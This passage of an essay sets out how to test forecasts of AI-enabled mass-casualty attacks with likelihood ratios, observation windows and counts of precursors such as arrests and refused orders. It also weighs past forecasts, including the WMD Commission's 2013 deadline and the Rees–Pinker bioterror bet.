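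### One claim worked through

Suppose someone claims that AI would cause one mass-casualty attack every ten years if nobody stopped any. They also think prevention stops half of these attacks and that attackers take two years on average to prepare. All three numbers are illustrative.

Prevention reduces the rate of successful attacks from 0.1 to 0.05 a year. Dividing 3.0 by 0.05 gives 60 years of effective exposure. Over such a long period, preparation time adds its average of two years, so the window is about 62 years. A window starting in March 2023 would close in 2085. Reaching the weaker ratio would take about 24 years, until 2047.

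Prevention accounts for 30 of those 62 years and preparation for only two. If one attack in ten also went unrecognised, the window would grow by almost seven more years. When attacks are rare, a small disagreement about prevention therefore changes the window much more than a large disagreement about how long attackers need to prepare.

Now suppose one attempt in ten succeeds, so an attack every ten years means one attempt a year. If the authorities detect half the attempts, they should find one every two years on average. Dividing 3.0 by that rate of 0.5 a year gives six years, and adding two for preparation gives about eight. This assumes the authorities discover each attempt only when the attacker is ready. If they usually discovered attempts earlier, the window would be closer to six years.

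An arrest that prevents an attack also adds an attempt to the record, so police work that lengthens the 62-year window can shorten the eight-year one. This doesn't apply to people who give up before doing anything noticeable.

Because an eight-year window is practical and a 62-year window isn't, we can use precursors, the lesser events that should accompany a real threat, to test a claim that we usually can't test with successful attacks. But the length of the window depends heavily on the share of attempts that the authorities detect. If they found only one in ten, the window for attempts would be about 32 years.

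### Which precursors to count

A useful precursor should be hard to explain except as part of an effort to hurt people. Most events that make headlines fail that test, including hoaxes, questions to chatbots about poisons, and the research in Anthropic's report.

Four kinds of event would be more informative:

| Event to count | Who has the information | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Someone obtains, or seriously tries to obtain, an agent in order to hurt people | Police and prosecutors | Arrests and convictions, with the agent's general type and the intended scale |
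| A supplier refuses an order and police confirm a harmful purpose | DNA suppliers and police | Yearly totals of orders refused, referred and confirmed |
| An AI company reports a user who has stated an intention to attack | AI companies and police | Yearly totals of referrals, and how many users had begun practical work |
| Someone releases an agent but harms few people or nobody | Health agencies and police | Confirmed deliberate releases, including those discovered years later |

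The referral totals depend on cooperation between companies and police, which was missing in the ChatGPT cases. A company can count suspicious conversations, but only investigators can find out whether a user bought equipment. Without that follow-up, a rising total might only mean the company improved its filters.

Some of the laws needed for such reporting already exist. Anterola and colleagues write that the incident reports required by the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 could become "an invaluable resource" for improving risk estimates. They were discussing cyberattacks, however, and for biology they found the evidence too limited to support any numerical threshold. Reports from AI companies would also not cover anyone who used an open-weight model on their own computer, so the counts from police and suppliers would still be needed.

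All these counts should include serious attempts in which AI played no known part. As chatbots become as common as search engines, most plotters will have used one for something, so a count limited to AI users would rise even if AI didn't help them. If AI does make attacks easier, the total number of serious attempts should also rise.

That total was not zero before AI, which complicates the calculation. Some would-be poisoners and small groups were always going to try, so the question is whether there are more attempts than before. If *n* attempts come to light in T years, the likelihood ratio becomes:

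**Likelihood ratio = (λ₁/λ₀)ⁿ × e^(−(λ₁ − λ₀)T)**

Here λ₁ and λ₀ are the rates of detected attempts under the two claims. Each detected attempt multiplies the odds by λ₁/λ₀, and each passing year lowers them. Suppose the authorities used to detect one serious attempt a year, and the claim is that AI has doubled this to two. If they keep detecting one a year, each year multiplies the odds in favour of doubling by 2 × e^(−1), or 0.74, and after ten years the odds have fallen by a factor of about 20. If they detect two a year instead, each year multiplies the odds by 1.47, and after about eight years the odds have risen by a factor of 20.

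The baseline is closer to zero if we count only attempts to kill on a large scale. Carus found only two groups in the twentieth century that clearly wanted to do this with biological weapons. One detected attempt of this kind every two years would be far above the historical rate, and a few years of observation would be enough to notice the change.

Nobody knows what share of attempts the authorities detect, but overlapping records could give a rough estimate. Suppose AI companies identified 20 users who turned out to have begun real projects, and police had independently found five of them. That would suggest that police find about a quarter of such people. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. The estimate for police would probably be too high, because someone careless enough to confide in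 a chatbot is likely to be careless elsewhere.

### When the risk keeps changing

The windows above are based on a constant rate, but AI models keep improving. If a new model makes attacks much easier, the absence of attacks under older models is little evidence about the new one.

When the rate changes, the expected number of attacks is the sum of each period's rate multiplied by its length. Suppose the rate was 0.01 a year from March 2023 until Anthropic introduced Mythos 5 in June 2026, and 0.5 a year after that. Even if attackers needed no preparation time, we would expect only 0.28 attacks by early December 2026, with nearly 90% of that total coming from the last six months. The chance of seeing none would be 75%. Most of the 3.7 years would not be evidence about the current rate, which is the one that matters now.

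This is a legitimate reason to give a claim about new models a new window. It can also become a permanent excuse, because there will always be a newer model. A three-part rule can prevent that.

A new window should open only when someone states a new rate and names the AI ability that justifies it. A controlled test, with a passing mark set in advance, should show that AI has gained that ability. A new model's release or a higher score on a general exam would not be enough. GovAI proposes thresholds for AI help with identifying epidemic pathogens, with laboratory skills and with planning an attack.

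The old observation window should also run until its original end date, since the release of a better model in 2026 doesn't make a claim about the models of 2023 any more likely to be true.

Finally, anyone who keeps making new claims should keep a running total of the attacks those claims led people to expect, counting each year once, at the rate they gave at the time. Suppose a forecaster predicted 0.5 attacks a year in March 2023, then restarted the observation window in mid-2025 and again in mid-2026, each time at the same rate. The latest window covers only half a year, but the total over 3.7 years is about 1.9 expected attacks, or 1.0 if preparation takes two years on average. Once the total reaches three without an attack, the forecaster's method has failed by the 1-to-20 standard, and their next forecast deserves much less trust.

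A claim that the risk is rising quickly can be tested over a shorter window than a claim that it is constant. Suppose the chance of an attack was 0.3% a year in March 2023 and doubles every year. By December 2026 it would have reached about 3.9% a year, but there would still be a 95% chance of having seen no attack. If the doubling continued, the expected total number of attacks would reach three in 2032, or late in 2033 if preparation takes two years. At a constant 0.3% a year, reaching three would take 1,000 years. People who say the danger is growing exponentially should therefore be willing to name a fairly near date by which they expect an attack.

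### The forecast for the end of 2013

Several warnings from before the chatbot era had deadlines that have now passed, so we can see how well their windows worked.

*World at Risk*, published in December 2008 by the congressionally established Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism, forecast that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013 unless the world acted decisively and with great urgency. It judged that the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear. The commission's follow-up report card, *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism* (2010), restates the forecast.

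This warning was better than most because it gave a date and a rough probability, but it was much vaguer about what would count as fulfilling it. The Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* describes it as a forecast about biological or nuclear weapons. Commissioner Henry Sokolski told the association that it relied on a government estimate under which the attack could be a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people". Commissioner Graham Allison described it to Congress as a forecast of a "successful" nuclear or biological attack, according to the Belfer Center's *Testimony to the House Armed Services Committee*. The WMD Commission's 2010 report card, issued just over a year after the forecast, went further and warned that the likely attack would "fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies".

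In April 2013, police arrested James Dutschke for mailing letters laced with ricin, one of which threatened the president, according to the Justice Department. The Christian Science Monitor's *Mississippi man pleads guilty to sending ricin-laced letters to President Obama* reports that the judge who received one was unharmed and that the letters to Barack Obama and a senator never reached them. In a separate case, the Justice Department's *New Boston, Texas Woman Sentenced For Ricin Letters* calls the offence of possessing a toxin for use as a weapon "a biological weapons charge".

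One could therefore say that the forecast came true if any use of a toxin as a weapon counts as terrorism with a weapon of mass destruction. Under Allison's reading, it failed unless mailing a letter that harmed nobody counts as success. No known biological or nuclear attack between the report and the end of 2013 came close to the one the report card described.

The commission's forecast of a probability just over 50% for a period of about five years implies a rate of roughly 0.14 attacks a year. At that rate, the chance of seeing no attacks by the deadline was almost 50%. Compared with a view that expected almost none, the likelihood ratio is about 1 to 2, which would lower an undecided reader's belief in the forecast from 50% to 33%. This result justified more confidence among the forecast's critics, but it did not refute the forecast. At a constant rate of 0.14 attacks a year, reaching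 a ratio of 1 to 20 would take about 22 years without an attack, until the end of 2030.

"More likely than not" is thus a safe forecast. It sounds alarming beforehand, and if nothing happens, the forecaster can reply that the chance of that was nearly even. People who publish such forecasts should give an actual probability. A forecaster who was 95% sure of an attack within five years would have given only a 1-in-20 chance of reaching the end of 2013 without one.

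The forecast applied only if the world didn't act first, so if no attack came, the commission could reply that prevention had worked. Its own report card makes that reply harder to use. In January 2010 the commission gave the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly enough to keep a biological attack from causing mass casualties, and said that the risk had continued to grow. But the F was for response rather than prevention, where the commission acknowledged progress. The grade shows that the commissioners didn't think their condition had been met by then, though it can't show how many plots the authorities stopped later.

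Their reasons for the forecast were that terrorists were seeking such weapons, the weapons suited their tactics, terrorist networks had global reach and the technology was spreading. All four could have been true even if the rate of attacks was far below 0.14 a year. The report card was also inconsistent about capability. It said that developing biological weapons was well within al-Qaeda's present capabilities, then that the group would acquire the capability if it recruited skilled bioscientists. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* complained in December 2008 that the commission had never explained how it arrived at "more likely than not", beyond saying that it had talked to many experts. Allison told Congress that it had consulted more than 250. The commission still needed to show how their views led to the forecast, because without the reasoning nobody could tell which part of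 it had failed.

### The wager on a million casualties

The astronomer Martin Rees bet that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020 (Rees, 2021, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*). The psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him in 2017. The stake was $400, with the winnings going to charity, and Rees said he fervently hoped to lose.

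Their terms were clearer than the commission's about scale and timing. They were also much broader than a forecast of attacks, because "bioerror" covered accidents. They excluded natural pandemics, and suggested counting people who needed hospital treatment as casualties and leaving out indirect deaths.

Rees's reasoning was much like today's warnings about AI. He expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster, and he worried about lone "weirdos" as well as terrorist groups. Pinker replied that few people want senseless destruction and fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous pathogen. He also argued that doomsday predictions get more respect than their record deserves because pessimists seem serious and optimists seem naive.

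Covid-19 then easily passed the bet's threshold of a million casualties, so the outcome depended on where the virus came from. Rees and Pinker had not planned for a disaster whose cause nobody could establish. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had passed from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. But the two men agreed that they could not dismiss a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan, and they put off the decision.

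Matt Ridley, a science writer who knows both men and favours the laboratory explanation, describes the rule the two men adopted in 2022. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had said that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Ridley expected none of them to say so, for reasons that had little to do with the evidence. Some agencies had no view, and he thought the Chinese agency would never endorse the idea.

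The agreed rule for settling the bet came from the forecasting website Metaculus. Its question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), resolved "No", so Pinker won. But Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, called the original bet "too-vague-to-settle" and wrote that winning it did not resolve the scientific question. He told Ridley that he would put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6. On Pinker's own estimate, Rees's prediction had probably come true even though Rees lost the bet.

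Other experts would give a lower figure. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, members of a World Health Organization advisory group concluded in June 2025 that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, though they could not be certain without more data.

The wager shows that a forecast can have a precise deadline and still fail as a test. Its rule made the bet possible to settle by replacing a question about the virus with one about what agencies would say. A window for AI-enabled attacks needs a similar rule, because police may take years to identify an attacker or establish whether AI helped. A better rule would have an independent panel assign a probability to each disputed event and publish it even if the panel can't choose a winner. The rule should also separate attacks from accidents. If Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory, that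 would be a reason to worry about laboratory safety, but it would be almost no evidence of how many people want to start an epidemic.

### Warnings after 2001 and the opposite error

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters, senior US officials became preoccupied with the threat of terrorists using weapons of mass destruction. Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly because officials wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had such weapons and might give them to al-Qaeda. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed around 200,000 Iraqi civilians and more than 4,400 American service members.

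Terrorists later used unconventional weapons, but crude ones that killed few people. Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the bombers, said the explosions killed people but the chlorine did not. The branch later became Islamic State, which at its height had about 30,000 fighters and could tax a population larger than New York City's. Even so, it managed to produce only mustard gas of relatively low concentration.

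These cases involved chemical weapons, so they don't directly test warnings about biology. But they show that a large, rich and determined group could fall far short of what officials feared. They also show that false alarms can do great harm, which is a good reason to ask that warnings include a rate and a date. The fear that terrorists would get such weapons came with neither, so no number of years without an attack could have proved it wrong. The claim about Iraq's weapons could be tested by searching for them, and soon after the invasion it was clear that the claim was wrong. A laboratory trial can likewise settle a claim about AI long before the attack record does.

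But officials made the opposite mistake before September 2001. The CIA repeatedly warned them that al-Qaeda was planning a large attack, possibly in the United States. They worried more about hostile states and discounted the idea that a group without a country could do so much damage. The economist Thomas Schelling had described this error in 1962, in a preface to Roberta Wohlstetter's book about Pearl Harbor, as "a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

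Pinker comes close to this mistake when he argues that the odds are against any extreme event that has never happened. His argument is a sound starting point, since most imaginable disasters never occur. But thirty years without a particular kind of attack can rule out only rates above about 10% a year, and a risk of 5% a year would be alarming. Before September 11, 2001, nobody had used hijacked airliners to kill thousands of people. The CIA's warnings were precursors, and officials would have judged the danger far better by giving them more weight than by counting past attacks.

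People could make Schelling's error again when an observation window closes. If someone thought that one AI-enabled mass-casualty attack every two years was as likely as almost none, six years of effective exposure without an attack would lower their belief in the higher rate from 50% to about 5%. If the higher rate were instead one attack every ten years, their belief in it would fall only to 35%, and that rate would still be unlike anything in the historical record.
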